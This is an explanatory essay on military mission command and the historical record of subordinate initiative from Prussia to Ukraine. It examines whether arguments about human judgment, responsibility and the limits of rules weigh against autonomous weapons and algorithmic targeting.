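# Soldiers' initiative and responsibility, and the argument that war needs human judgment

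## What is being claimed about soldiers, judgment and rules?

Many armies train junior leaders to act on their own judgment when their orders no longer fit what is happening, and hold them responsible for the results. Military writers, philosophers and lawyers have argued from this practice that decisions to use force in war depend on human judgment, that no set of rules can replace that judgment, and that armies should therefore not hand such decisions to algorithms. People now make this argument in disputes over autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once someone has activated them, and over software that finds or ranks targets for a person to approve.

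A recent version of the argument comes from Ramos (2026), a former leader of US Army Rangers, an elite infantry force. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, written for the Modern War Institute at the US Military Academy, he argues that a person must keep the decision to kill in close ground combat. In August 2009, his platoon was twenty hours into a firefight in the Khowst mountains of Afghanistan. The Rangers had taken casualties and climbed from seven thousand feet to ten thousand. Radio intercepts indicated that enemy fighters were tracking the patrol and closing in. Snipers with high-power scopes reported enemy movement, and the machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised his men to fire, but they fired on the wrong place. The mistake left two Rangers wounded, one by a gunshot and the other by a ricochet that nearly blinded him. Ramos told his commander at once that the decision and the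 responsibility were his. He grants that software which compared sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome that day.

People who tell such stories may be defending any of three claims. The practical claim, about effectiveness, is that forces fight better when subordinates close to events make the decisions. The moral and legal claim, about responsibility, is that whoever uses force must be able to answer for it. The theoretical claim, about rules, is that no set of rules can settle all the cases war produces.

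Ramos's case is weaker evidence for these claims than it first appears. He was at the scene and made the wrong decision, but one mistake proves little about effectiveness either way, because that claim concerns how forces perform over many decisions. He was ready to answer for the shooting, but that doesn't establish that every use of force needs someone who is. A rule to fire only when several observers agree sounds prudent, but it would have allowed this shot. A rule requiring a fresh check on every friendly position might have stopped it, but that rule is easy to write after the event, and the claim concerns rules that someone has to write beforehand.

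Military doctrine tends not to separate three claims about initiative, responsibility and rules. *The Conduct of War*, a chapter of the US Marine Corps's manual on warfighting, argues within a few pages that subordinate commanders must decide on their own initiative, that individual responsibility is paramount, and that trying to impose precise order on combat leads to fighting by formula. These claims all support the same way of leading a company, but they support different conclusions about whether to replace a subordinate with a machine.

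### An order to hold a bridge

An invented example shows what leaving a decision to a subordinate involves. A brigade has to get a supply column across a river, and it sends a company ahead to hold the bridge. Under detailed command, which prescribes how to do a task as well as what to do, the company commander might receive this order:

> Leave at 0400 by the east road. Put First Platoon in the mill, Second Platoon in the orchard and Third Platoon behind the embankment. Open fire when enemy vehicles reach the crossroads. Stay in these positions until another company relieves you.

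Mission command (in German, *Auftragstaktik*) states the task and its purpose and leaves the method to the subordinate:

> Hold the bridge from 0600 until noon so that the supply column can cross. The final result desired is the whole column on the north bank by noon, fit to move on. You have three platoons, and artillery on call.

The lines about the column express the commander's intent, a short statement of an operation's purpose and desired result that guides subordinates when the plan fails. The phrase "final result desired" follows a technique in the Marine Corps Association's *Commander's Intent Defined*. The bridge has a counterpart in a training exercise from the Association's *The Commander's Intent*, where the stated purpose is to secure a bridge so that a larger unit can move north. An enemy squad then immobilises a vehicle and seriously wounds a platoon commander, and the student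 has three minutes to issue new orders.

Suppose enemy shells destroy the bridge at 0700 and a scout finds a usable ford two kilometres upstream. Under the detailed order, the company either guards the destroyed bridge or calls brigade for instructions. Under the mission order, its commander knows why the bridge mattered, so she can move to the ford and hold that instead. She departs from the words "hold the bridge" to get the column across.

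Under the US Army's manual *Mission Command* (2019), she has a duty to act this way, not just permission. The Army calls this disciplined initiative. Subordinates follow the plan until they realise that it no longer suits the situation, then act to achieve the commander's intent and report when they can. If time permits, she should first try to reach her superior. She should also weigh the benefit of moving against the risk of disrupting coordination with other units. For example, if brigade plans to shell the ford at 0800 to keep the enemy away from it, a company that goes there unannounced will come under fire from its own side.

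Commanders therefore mix the two styles. The US Army advises tighter control when many units must coordinate closely, as in an air assault or a water crossing, and looser control in a pursuit. Even under tight control, it expects subordinates to use their initiative when their orders stop making sense.

Either version of the bridge order would come with rules of engagement, a force's own orders on when and how it may use force. They might include "fire on a vehicle only after identifying it as military" and "call no artillery within 300 metres of the village without brigade's approval". These rules apply alongside the legal duties of distinction (attack only military targets) and proportionality (cause no civilian harm excessive to the military advantage expected), and they bind the company commander even if she is free to choose her method. Some rules require more judgment than others. She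 can check the 300-metre limit on a map, but someone has to look at a vehicle and decide whether it is military.

### How the claims come apart

The case for letting the company commander choose the ford doesn't depend on a theory about the limits of rules. Even if brigade headquarters had the only copy of a complete rulebook for war, it might still be better for her to decide, because she can see the ford, headquarters can't, and a radio call takes time. The historian Martin van Creveld, in a passage that opens the doctrinal chapter *Command and Control Theory*, treats this as a general problem of missing information. An organisation that knows less than its task requires can process more information, or it can redesign itself and the task to need less. Mission command reduces what headquarters needs to know. An army can adopt it for that reason without considering blame. According to Stahel,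 in *Auftragstaktik (Mission Command)*, the German army before 1945 justified mission command only by its military effectiveness, whereas today's Bundeswehr, the German armed forces, also grounds it in ethics, law and accountability.

People can be responsible for what they do even when they have almost no discretion. A bank teller follows fixed procedures and is still accountable for the money in the till. Similarly, an army could prescribe every shot in advance, fight at least as well, and punish any soldier who fired otherwise. In that army, the claim about responsibility would be true and the other two claims would be false.

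Suppose instead that no rulebook can settle every case. Someone then has to judge, but that could be a general with good communications and a rested staff rather than a lieutenant under fire, so the claim doesn't show that initiative lower down is valuable. It may even conflict with the claim about responsibility. If Ramos had no way to know in advance which of his reports to distrust, it is harder to say what anyone could fairly blame him for. He accepted responsibility anyway, as the US Army expects of its commanders, who can delegate authority but not responsibility.

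### Initiative, autonomy and advice

An autonomous weapon has less in common with a soldier who acts on her own initiative than the word "autonomous" suggests. Initiative is a subordinate's freedom to choose how to act, or to depart from an order that no longer fits, in order to serve the commander's purpose. Bell (2025), in a paper for the US Army War College, defines lethal autonomous weapons as weapons that can independently select and engage targets. A missile that circles over an area and dives on any radar that switches on would meet his definition, but it has no initiative. It cannot conclude that the radar no longer matters because the aircraft it threatened have gone home. The company commander at the ford has a good deal of initiative, even though she needs brigade's approval to call artillery near the village.

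Engineers sometimes use "autonomy" in another sense. Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* contrasts automated systems, which follow clear, repeatable rules on unambiguous data, with autonomous ones, which interpret unstructured surroundings and choose among alternatives under uncertainty. The article's example is the Global Hawk, a US Air Force drone that is highly automated and uses a low level of autonomy only when it loses the link to its operators. It then lands itself at an emergency airfield, whereas a lieutenant who loses contact with headquarters has a duty to keep pursuing the commander's purpose.

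Heller (2023), a legal scholar critical of objections that rest on machines not being human, argues that saying a weapon "decides" to kill mistakenly likens it to a person. *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025) replies that, whatever goes on inside the machine, the moral question is about its taking over a role that people used to fill and that everyone had understood to rest on human judgment.

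A decision-support system leaves that role with a person, at least formally. It finds, ranks or recommends targets, and a person approves the attack. CBS News' *AI warfare is here* (2026) describes one used in African Lion 2026, a US-led exercise in Morocco. Staff in an operations centre hundreds of miles from the mock battlefield used Maven, a Pentagon system built by Palantir that looks for patterns in battlefield data and helps commanders choose targets. Lieutenant Colonel Ramon Leonguerrero told CBS News that one decision took three minutes and might have taken two or three hours five years earlier. A person approved the target and ordered an artillery unit to strike. Leonguerrero added that systems able to fire without a person already exist.

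The distinction matters commercially and politically. In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused to let its language models be used in fully autonomous weapons, which escalated its dispute with the US Department of Defense. CBS News, citing military and industry sources, reported that Anthropic's model Claude nonetheless helped Maven's users query their data in the Moroccan exercise. *Beyond Anthropic’s Red Line* (Opinio Juris, 2026) questions whether ruling out fully autonomous weapons is enough, since a human who approves a target may not have made a meaningful judgment about it.

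Policy writers often describe these arrangements by the person's place in a "loop". The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine* defines three kinds of system. A system with a human in the loop applies force only with human authorisation. A system with a human on the loop needs no authorisation, but a supervisor can override it. A system with a human out of the loop needs no authorisation and has no supervisor. A weapon with a human on the loop is still autonomous in Bell's sense, because it attacks unless somebody stops it.

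People also exercise judgment over autonomous weapons, but they do so earlier and in more general terms. Someone chooses the kind of target, the area and the hours, and the weapon selects the specific target. Deveraux (2026), in a US Army War College monograph, urges the Pentagon to define appropriate human judgment throughout the engagement process rather than focusing on what an operator can do after activation. On the ridge, software that warned Ramos that his reports contradicted each other would have been decision support, while a weapon that opened fire based on those reports would have been autonomous, no matter who had switched it on.

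### What each claim implies for algorithms

The claim about effectiveness favours whoever is best placed to decide, so it is not an objection to machines in themselves. Software can change who is best placed. If headquarters can gather and sort information in minutes, one reason for leaving decisions to the lieutenant weakens. If a machine at the ford chose better than the company commander, the argument for giving her discretion would also apply to the machine. Only evidence can settle whether it would choose better, and the answer may vary with the setting. Ramos allows that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean.

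The claim about responsibility does not depend on how well the machine performs, because even a weapon that made fewer mistakes than any soldier would leave open who answers for the mistakes it did make. One reply is that its commander does, just as commanders answer for their troops. But the US Army also makes subordinates accountable to their commanders for how they use delegated authority. The company commander has to explain why she left the bridge, and a missile can't be held to account in that way. A soldier at African Lion told CBS News that "we can never delegate the responsibility of the decisions over to a computer". *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) argues that any accountability gap comes from deliberate or negligent institutional choice and is not inherent in the technology. On that view, responsibility limits how armies may organise their use of algorithms but does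 not rule out any particular algorithm.

Heller sorts objections to autonomous weapons into deontological ones, which hold that machine killing is wrong in itself, and consequentialist ones, which predict bad results. An appeal to effectiveness is consequentialist. An appeal to responsibility can be either, since someone may think we owe it to the dead to hold someone responsible for their deaths, or only that soldiers take more care over a shot when they expect to answer for it.

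The claim about rules applies most directly to older algorithms, in which a programmer writes out the steps a machine follows. If the claim is true, such a machine will eventually face a situation its programmer never considered, such as a fallen bridge. A soldier who has only a checklist will face the same problem, but the claim doesn't show that a person left to judge will judge well. The claim may not apply to machine-learning systems, because they learn their behaviour from examples rather than from rules people write down in advance. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, treats the spread of modern machine learning into more kinds of military operation as a more urgent issue than autonomy itself, which earlier and more limited weapons already had.

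## How did armies come to rely on the initiative of subordinates?

European armies began to rely on their subordinates' initiative because they grew too large for one commander to watch, and because better rifles and artillery drove soldiers out of the tight formations in which an officer could control them by voice. The Prussian army, and the German army that grew out of it, set down its response in a series of manuals that other armies later studied and copied. Generals got real latitude before sergeants and privates did, and historians still disagree about how often the lower ranks used it.

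### From Jena to Moltke

In the mid-eighteenth century, Frederick the Great of Prussia could hope to direct a battle from a hilltop. His armies usually numbered between 20,000 and 37,000 men and fought in lines that moved by drill. Napoleon's armies were much larger and had to spread out over several roads to move and feed themselves, so his marshals made many decisions out of his sight.

Armies using the two methods fought at Jena on 14 October 1806. *Initiative within the Philosophy of Auftragstaktik* (Sonnenberger, 2013), a thesis by a German officer at the US Army's staff college, opens with the historian Robert Citino's account of the battle. Marshal Lannes had seized a bridgehead over the river Saale on his own initiative the night before. Marshal Ney then pushed into the French line without orders and outran the corps on either side of him, which had to fight their way up to relieve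 him. A newly arrived Prussian division might still have prevented defeat, but it halted within range of French skirmishers and formed line "as if on the parade ground".

The defeat discredited the army's elderly leaders and gave reformers around Gerhard von Scharnhorst and August von Gneisenau a chance to rebuild it. They created a corps of educated staff officers and wanted commanders to state objectives clearly while leaving room for individual action. Carl von Clausewitz later supplied the theory in *On War*. The infantry regulations of 1812 still consisted mostly of drill, but they made an exception for skirmishers, who fought in loose order: "The soldier is in most cases on his own." He needed judgment and cunning as well as good aim. He could choose his cover and targets but could not change his task. New regulations in 1847 were almost twice as long and prescribed movement more mechanically,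 but they left the chapter on skirmishing unchanged.

Historians dispute how much the later practice owed to these reformers. Jörg Muth, in The Strategy Bridge's *The Language of Mission Command and the Necessity of an Historical Approach*, traces mission command back to the seventeenth century. In *Auftragstaktik (Mission Command)*, Stahel follows Stephan Leistenschneider, who wrote the first scholarly study of its origins, and dates its beginning to December 1858. Prince William, the new regent of Prussia, then ordered his generals to stop interfering prematurely in their subordinates' work, because he believed interference killed their love of the service and kept them from learning independence. Prince Friedrich Karl, who commanded III Corps, took up the order enthusiastically. He recorded a story about a staff officer who had calmly carried out an instruction. A general told the man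 that the king had made him a staff officer so that he would know when to disobey.

The practice's age matters to foreign armies that hope to copy it. They may be unable to acquire an old national habit, but they have a better chance of adopting something that one generation of officers introduced by decree, training and argument.

Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the Prussian General Staff until 1888, did the most to put the idea of relying on subordinates' initiative into words. At the staff's war games in 1858, he objected to how much paper officers used for their orders, and said an order should contain only what the subordinate could not work out for himself. In his *Instructions for Large Unit Commanders* of 1869, he wrote, "The higher the authority, the shorter and more general will the orders be," with each lower level adding whatever precision it needs. He also warned that officers would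 often have to act without orders, based on their understanding of what their superior wanted. The instructions covered divisions, corps and armies, so they gave freedom to generals but contained little about a captain's job.

### The wars of 1866 and 1870

Prussia tested the method against Austria in 1866. On the evening of 2 July, patrols from the Prussian First Army found what turned out to be the main Austrian army near Königgrätz. Moltke decided that First Army would hold the Austrians in front while Second Army struck their right flank. Constantin von Alvensleben, a general in the Guards, had just been ordered to take up a defensive position when a neighbouring division asked for help. He marched without waiting for his superior's approval and around noon relieved Prussian troops who were close to defeat in a wood. General von Bonin, who commanded I Corps, had permission to advance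 early but waited for orders from his direct superior, and his first troops arrived at half past four in the afternoon. Alvensleben received Prussia's highest decoration for bravery. Sonnenberger, who mentions that Alvensleben was his ancestor, observes that the award in effect turned Alvensleben's conduct into doctrine.

The war against France in 1870 showed the harm the same habit could do. Moltke planned to trap the French near the border, and he ordered General von Steinmetz's First Army to a position from which it could strike their flank. Steinmetz instead took the direct route and ran into the French at Spicheren on 6 August. He blocked the roads reserved for Second Army and spoiled the encirclement. The Prussians won at Spicheren but lost two men for every French casualty, whereas at Königgrätz the Austrians had lost four for every Prussian. Moltke spent the following days assigning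 roads and directions himself, and he limited the freedom of his First and Second Armies. Steinmetz tried to keep his independence by hiding the location of his headquarters. On 18 August, near Gravelotte, he attacked head-on before the decisive move against the French flank had begun, and large numbers of his men died for little purpose.

These attacks did less damage than they might have, because other Prussian commanders marched towards the sound of the guns and the French mostly stayed where they were. A more active enemy could have punished a general who attacked alone. The General Staff passed over this problem in its official histories. It explained Steinmetz's actions at length without condemning them, and it praised Friedrich Karl for a premature and failed attack at Missunde in the Danish war of 1864, where Moltke thought it nearly impossible to cross the river. Sonnenberger concludes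 that the staff wanted officers to act without fear of being judged in hindsight. That may be a sensible way to train officers, but it makes the staff's case studies poor evidence that initiative works.

The Russian general Karl Woide was the first foreign observer to credit the German victory over the French to the initiative of subordinates. In The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing*, the retired Greek general Panagiotis Gkartzonikas summarises Woide's book on the subject, published in German in 1895. Woide thought that German initiative had struck the French like a newly perfected weapon, and he wanted every army to make initiative a professional duty. He also called for limits. Initiative, he wrote, did not mean a rage to attack anywhere or marching to the guns regardless of circumstances, and subordinates had to be guided by the common purpose. Russian military academies taught his books,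 but this had little effect on the army's leaders. His work had more influence in Germany, where critics later blamed it for encouraging too much independence.

### Writing disobedience into the regulations

German officers argued for decades over how much initiative to allow subordinates. One group, whom their opponents called "normal-tacticians", included General Wilhelm von Scherff and wanted standard, binding procedures for the attack. An infantry assault under modern fire required many units to use their weapons together, and these officers could not see how that would work if each leader chose his own method.

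Opponents of this freedom lost the argument over the German infantry regulations of 1888, which extended it from generals to the officers who led battalions and companies. A battalion commander was to give each company a mission and let its captain choose the method, intervening only when a misunderstanding threatened to turn the battle in the wrong direction. The regulations also expected junior leaders to seize opportunities and made non-commissioned officers responsible for how they used their squads. In a foreword, Kaiser Wilhelm II threatened to retire any officer who narrowed the latitude the text allowed. Superiors were to punish breaches of the parade drill but use teaching to correct mistakes in the part on battle.

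The word *Auftragstaktik* came into print in the following decade. After studying the Boer War and the Russo-Japanese War, the army revised the regulations again in 1906. According to *Infantry Doctrine-5*, a history of the German army before 1914, the drafting commission included traditionalists who favoured attacking without thought of danger, reformers who favoured delegation, and a General von Bülow who accepted dispersed formations but not delegated command. The new regulations went further than any earlier ones, making it "an obligation of the subordinate not to obey" when events had overtaken an order or the superior could not have known the circumstances. The subordinate had to report what he had done and bore full responsibility. The drafters wrote that inaction was a worse fault than choosing the wrong action, but they also warned against arbitrary decisions and against officers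 who put their own cleverness in place of obedience.

Writers of the period worked out what this meant for the wording of orders. In one essay, translated by The Tactical Notebook, a newsletter on military history, a regiment attacks with two battalions forward and a third behind, and its commander sees a threat on the left. He should tell the third battalion only to cover the regiment's left flank. If he also tells it to occupy Cherry Hill, it will need a new order once the regiment moves forward, because a battalion on the hill will no longer cover the flank. This is true even if the hill is a good position at first and the battalion's commander was already planning to occupy it. The shorter order stays valid because it states the purpose, which the battalion can keep serving from new positions as the regiment moves.

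### What happened in 1914

Germany went to war in August 1914 with commanders trained in this doctrine. In East Prussia, General Hermann von François disregarded his instructions and attacked the Russians at the border. His superiors learned of the battle when his artillery asked for more ammunition. He won, and nobody punished him. Later that month he delayed an attack, and the army's new chief of staff, Erich Ludendorff, had to urge him twice to make it. The Germans still encircled the Russian Second Army.

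In the west the same habits contributed to failure. The war plan required three German armies to swing through Belgium and northern France in step. Moltke's nephew, now head of the supreme command, directed them from Koblenz and then Luxembourg, too far away to control them. On 1 and 2 September he received no reports from First or Second Army. On the evening of 2 September he decided that Second Army should envelop the French while First Army guarded its flank. General von Kluck of First Army had meanwhile decided on his own to turn and attack the French flank, and told the supreme command on 4 September. His turn blocked Second Army's path and exposed the German advance to an attack from Paris. Third Army took a rest day on 5 September, and kept to it even after its commander learned that the gap to his neighbour was widening to thirty kilometres. The French attacked from Paris that day.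 On 9 September the Germans broke off the battle and withdrew.

Sonnenberger (2014), in *Mission Command During the War of Movement in World War I*, blames several factors. German doctrine did not require commanders to report during a battle, and few of them saw why neighbouring commanders needed to know their intentions. The command structure was improvised, and communications were too slow and carried too little information. In 1870 the army had moved towards the enemy and trusted units to converge on the fighting. The 1914 plan followed a timetable, and Sonnenberger finds no sign that officers discussed what this change meant for their freedom to act.

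The German army fought on both fronts in the same weeks with the same manuals, so comparing them comes close to a natural experiment. In the east, where a single field army had room to manoeuvre, a wilful corps commander did little lasting harm. In the west, where three field armies depended on each other, wilful army commanders helped to lose the campaign. The comparison is imperfect because the opponents and the quality of the senior leadership also differed, but it supports the view that initiative works when those exercising it keep each other informed, or when their actions do not need close coordination.

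### Sergeants and privates

In trench warfare the German army moved some decisions much further down the chain of command. By 1916 Colonel Fritz von Lossberg had worked out that messages between the front line and a division's headquarters took eight to ten hours each way in battle. If a division commander waited for reports, the attack would be over before he responded. Under the new defensive manual, the battalion commander at the front could withdraw under pressure, counterattack on his own decision and take command of reinforcements, even if their commander outranked him. Small groups could leave their trenches during a bombardment and strike attackers from the side. General Wilhelm von Balck, who wrote a study of tactics after the war, described a leader with two or three riflemen capturing as many as two hundred prisoners in a surprise counterattack. He also warned against leaving withdrawal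 to the troops' discretion, because some had abandoned their forward positions when facing only a strong patrol.

The attack manual of January 1918 applied the same thinking to the offensive. Assault units were to push deep into the enemy's defences and bypass strongpoints, leaving them to the troops behind. Everything depended, in the manual's words, on "quick and independent actions of all involved". The spring offensives broke into the Allied lines, but the attackers followed local success wherever it appeared, and the army ended up holding ground of no strategic value. It also lacked the supplies and transport to exploit its gains.

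It is less certain how closely practice matched these manuals. Stahel cites research by the historian Tony Cowan suggesting that trench warfare reduced the use of mission command on the Western Front from 1917, when the manuals seem to allow subordinates the most freedom. The manuals and Cowan's finding may be compatible, since an army can let a squad choose its own route through a trench system while prescribing the timing and boundaries of the attack in detail.

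On paper, the German peacetime army of the 1920s and 1930s extended the principle of initiative to every soldier. Its 1933 field manual, *Truppenführung* ("troop leadership"), called for independent effort "from the youngest soldier upwards" and for "independently thinking and acting fighters" on a battlefield where men had scattered to survive. It also restored the warning, dropped from the 1921 manual, that autonomy must not become arbitrariness.

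There are well-documented cases of sergeants acting in this spirit. When German gliders landed on the Belgian fort of Eben-Emael in May 1940, Sergeant Helmut Wenzel could not reach either of the lieutenants who should have taken charge, so he took command and carried on with the plan. In the Caucasus in 1942, a staff sergeant whose platoon was guarding his battalion's flank saw the battalion's attack stall. He left his task, led his men around the Soviet position and attacked it from behind. Setting aside an assigned mission, as the staff sergeant did, takes much more judgment than filling a gap in a familiar plan, as Wenzel did, and is riskier if the soldier has misread the battle.

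Advocates of mission command treat such cases as typical. Vandergriff, a retired US Army officer, writes in *How the Germans Defined Auftragstaktik* (2018) that the readiness to act reached down to the individual soldier. But Marco Sigg, who compared German theory with practice from 1869 to 1945, found that low-level leaders in the three Second World War divisions he studied seldom acted independently, because radio and the custom of leading from the front let their superiors direct them closely. A German training document of 1944 gave the proportions as "Deviation from the order 5%, adherence to it 95%." Sigg's divisions were mostly on the defensive in Russia in 1942 and 1943, so units in a fast advance may have behaved differently. His evidence is still better than a collection of heroic episodes, because he looked at what divisions normally did.

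Sigg found the opposite problem among senior commanders, who used mission command to excuse going well beyond their orders. He attributes this to ambition, rivalry and a steady overestimate of what an attack could achieve. The best-known case is from the invasion of France in May 1940. *Moltke's Mission Command Philosophy in the Twenty-First Century* (Rosseels, 2012) uses as an epigraph a staff order that required the leading armoured divisions to cross the river Meuse and added, "I don't care how you do it, that's completely up to you." General Heinz Guderian crossed and kept going. He ignored an order to halt, asked to be relieved of command when his superior confronted him, and was back in his post within hours. When he was then ordered to stay put and send out only reconnaissance, he advanced anyway, using a cable link to his headquarters so that German signals intelligence would not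 notice how far he had gone. The campaign was a great success, and there was little interest in asking whether he had served his commander's intent or his own.

### General von Sponeck's retreat

German commanders lost much of this latitude in the winter of 1941, when the Soviet army counterattacked. On 16 December Hitler forbade all withdrawals under threat of court martial. Several generals protested, asked to be dismissed, or retreated anyway. Lieutenant General Hans von Sponeck received the harshest punishment.

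Sponeck was holding the eastern end of the Crimea, around Kerch, to protect the rear of General Erich von Manstein's Eleventh Army while it besieged Sevastopol. Soviet troops began landing on 26 December. That day, and again on 28 December, Sponeck asked to fall back to the narrow neck of land to the west, where he could form a denser line. Manstein refused both times. On 29 December the Soviets landed at Feodosia, behind Sponeck's main force, where he had only an engineer battalion and some supporting units. Sponeck ordered a retreat and informed Manstein. Manstein ordered him to stop, but the order did not reach him.

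Manstein dismissed Sponeck. A court under Hermann Göring, the head of the air force, sentenced him to death, and Hitler reduced the sentence to six years' imprisonment. In July 1944, after the failed attempt on Hitler's life, Heinrich Himmler had Sponeck killed, although he had been in prison and could not have taken part. According to Sonnenberger, Sponeck's command had not even received Hitler's order against withdrawals when he decided to withdraw, and Hitler had arranged the reduced sentence before the trial, which was meant to frighten other generals.

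Sponeck's lawyer used reasoning close to that of the regulations of 1906. He argued that Sponeck had acted lawfully if, after careful examination, he judged that the order no longer fitted the situation and replaced it with a decision that served his superior's known intent. The court therefore had to ask what the situation had been when Manstein refused, how it had changed, and whether Sponeck could reasonably think that retreat fitted Manstein's wider plan. The last question is the hard one because Manstein had already considered a withdrawal and rejected it twice, so Sponeck could not claim that his superior had overlooked the option. But Sponeck could point to the landing at Feodosia, which Manstein had not taken into account in either refusal.

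Manstein later wrote that he had not dismissed Sponeck because he acted on his own authority, which Manstein had often done himself. He suspected that Sponeck had cut his radio link to avoid an order to stay. Sponeck's operations officer, who was not a neutral witness, blamed the loss of contact on bad weather, a shortage of radios and a telephone exchange lost in the landing. Sonnenberger considers the retreat professionally sound. The case also shows a weakness in the doctrine, which permitted disobedience when circumstances had changed but let superiors decide afterwards whether they had changed enough.

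Sponeck disobeyed to save his troops and his army's position, not as an act of moral resistance, and Sonnenberger cautions against treating the generals who defied the order as opponents of Hitler. The historian Erik Grimmer-Solem has since documented that troops under Sponeck's command cooperated with the SS units that murdered Jews in southern Ukraine earlier in 1941. The German armed forces killed prisoners and civilians on a vast scale while giving their officers more discretion than most armies allowed. Officers use initiative to serve their commander's purpose, so when that purpose is criminal, using initiative well makes the crime more efficient.

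### How other armies took it up

American officers had studied German methods since the nineteenth century. In the 1930s a German exchange officer, Adolf von Schell, explained "mission tactics" to the US Army's infantry school. The US Army adopted the approach as doctrine only in the 1980s, when it expected to fight a larger Soviet force in Europe. The Marine Corps did the same in 1989, in the first edition of its warfighting manual. Britain's army also moved in this direction in the 1980s, under General Nigel Bagnall. Israel's army had valued the initiative of junior leaders since its early wars, and later adopted mission command as formal doctrine.

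In 1999 General Charles Krulak, then head of the US Marine Corps, gave the name "strategic corporal" to a junior leader whose choices could affect the outcome of a whole operation. In his article *The Strategic Corporal*, he imagines a corporal on a humanitarian mission in a foreign city, with rival armed groups closing in and television cameras nearby. Krulak thought that marines might have to deliver aid, keep the peace and fight within three city blocks on a single day, and he concluded that the Corps should train corporals to make good decisions in such conditions. But a general who agrees that a corporal's choices can matter this much might prefer to supervise the corporal more closely, and modern communications make this much easier than it was for Lossberg.

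Current US Army doctrine encourages initiative but qualifies it. The 2019 manual says that decentralised execution should be "appropriate to the situation" and lists competence, mutual trust and shared understanding among the principles it depends on. General Mark Milley, then the Army's chief of staff, was bolder in 2017, when he said he wanted subordinates to know that they could disobey a specific order to accomplish its purpose. This is close to what German regulations had required in 1906.

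Practice has lagged behind doctrine. Gkartzonikas cites David Barno and Nora Bensahel, who found that mission command in the US Army often remains an aspiration, held back by bureaucracy, micromanagement, fear of risk and distrust. Eitan Shamir, who compared the American, British and Israeli armies, found one gap between understanding the idea and writing it into doctrine, and another between the doctrine and what commanders do on operations. Education is part of the problem. Česūnas, in *Auftragstaktik*, reports that for more than twenty years Lithuania's military academy graded cadets mainly on how accurately they could reproduce doctrine from memory.

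An analysis of the 2003 invasion of Iraq found that British orders were more detailed than those of twenty years earlier, although the army had adopted mission command in the meantime. British forces still took Basra. An army can evidently believe that it practises mission command while its orders become more detailed, so anyone measuring the effect of initiative has to look at orders and decisions rather than rely on the manual.

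### Does it win battles?

The strongest advocates of mission command base their argument on German performance in the Second World War. Muth claims that German officers commanded better than their opponents in most battles at the tactical level, and he credits this mainly to mission command. He cites an American intelligence report about a regiment that needed three days, with overwhelming artillery and air support, to take a position from an understrength German battalion. A twenty-two-year-old lieutenant had commanded the battalion for the last two days because all his superiors were dead. Vandergriff adds the historian James Corum's point that Germany had few material advantages over the Allies in 1940, and was often at a disadvantage, so its victory in France needs another explanation.

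Corum's point weakens the old explanation from masses of tanks, but it does not show that initiative in particular made the difference, since German officers also differed from their opponents in their education and selection. They learned through war games and exercises that forced quick decisions, and the interwar army trained leaders to plan two levels above their own posts. Vandergriff himself credits the system's success mainly to how it selected and developed leaders. If he is right, an army that copied the latitude but skipped the training should not expect the same results. Initiative may not explain the lieutenant's stand either. He was defending a prepared position, and his men may have held it because they trusted each other and were skilled soldiers.

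The evidence from Spicheren has the same problem. Some Prussian brigades there lost more than a fifth of their men and could still attack, and many front-line battalions had probably lost most of their junior officers. Sonnenberger takes this as a sign that the army had successfully trained its soldiers to act without orders. But he describes men keeping in line, moving in the direction they had been given and continuing the assault after their leaders fell, which drill and cohesion would also produce. A better test of initiative would be whether a unit changed its task when the situation changed, and he notes that the official histories contained no examples of this from the lowest ranks.

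Initiative also had drawbacks that its admirers tend to leave out. German officers led from the front, where they could see and decide, and many died there. Five weeks into the invasion of the Soviet Union, the 20th Panzer Division reported that its infantry had lost half its officers. Sigg could not separate the effect of mission command from that of the army's wider willingness to take risks, but a system that depends on well-trained leaders is vulnerable when it loses them so fast. Stahel draws on Sigg's work to reject the idea of a golden age in which German doctrine and practice agreed.

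Since 2022 the debate has moved to Ukraine. The *Financial Times*, *The Economist* and the retired Australian general Mick Ryan have all attributed Ukrainian successes to mission command learned from NATO, in contrast to Russia's rigid control. Gkartzonikas agrees that Russian commanders have shown little initiative, but he doubts that mission command explains Ukraine's successes, because that would mean an army of Soviet descent had mastered in a few years, or even months, what Western armies have struggled with for decades. He thinks it at least as likely that commentators call anything that works on the battlefield mission command, or that Ukraine succeeded without practising it. His argument is not based on a field study and does not show how Ukrainian units make decisions. The Red Army's defeat of the Wehrmacht is, however, a major precedent for winning without mission command.

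## Why is war said to be too chaotic for fixed rules?

The claim that no set of rules can settle every case in war owes most to Carl von Clausewitz, a Prussian officer who fought against Napoleon. In *On War*, unfinished when he died in 1831, he argues that armies meet resistance that plans leave out, rely on mostly unreliable information, and face an enemy who reacts. He concludes that no theory can tell a commander what to do. But he also thought that armies could not manage without routine, especially in the lower ranks, which makes his work hard to use in defense of the individual soldier's judgment.

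### What makes war hard to direct

Friction is Clausewitz's word for the accidents, errors, fatigue and fear that make action in war differ from the plan. According to *Clausewitzian Friction and Future War* (Watts, 2004), he first used it in a letter to his future wife less than three weeks before the Prussian defeat at Jena. In *On War*, he explains it with the example of a traveller who expects to finish the last two stages of a journey by evening, four or five leagues on a good road. The traveller finds no fresh horses at the next station, then meets hills and bad roads in the dark, and ends up glad of any lodging at all. These setbacks are ordinary, but an army suffers many more of them because it consists of individuals, and even the least important man in a battalion can delay the rest. Danger, exhaustion and weather make this worse. Fog can keep a report from reaching the general,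 and rain can turn a three-hour march into an eight-hour one.

A simple calculation, which is not from Clausewitz, shows why small delays matter. If a plan needs ten units to arrive on time, and each independently has a 95 per cent chance of doing so, the chance that all ten do is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60 per cent. With twenty units it is 36 per cent, so the plan would fail more often than it succeeds even though each unit is reliable.

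Commanders also have to make decisions with bad information. Clausewitz thought most reports in war were false and fear multiplied the errors, since people believe bad news more readily than good and exaggerate it. He considered an officer lucky if his reports contradicted each other, because the officer would then examine them. He thought an inexperienced officer was in more danger when each report happened to confirm the last. Ramos's reports in Afghanistan agreed with each other and misled him.

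Fixed rules are also hard to apply in war because the enemy adapts to them. An opponent who learns that a general always attacks the left flank will strengthen that flank, whereas an engineer can rely on a table of loads because steel doesn't change in response to his plans. Clausewitz argued that a theory can deal only with classes of cases, while each clash with a living opponent is an individual case that someone has to judge.

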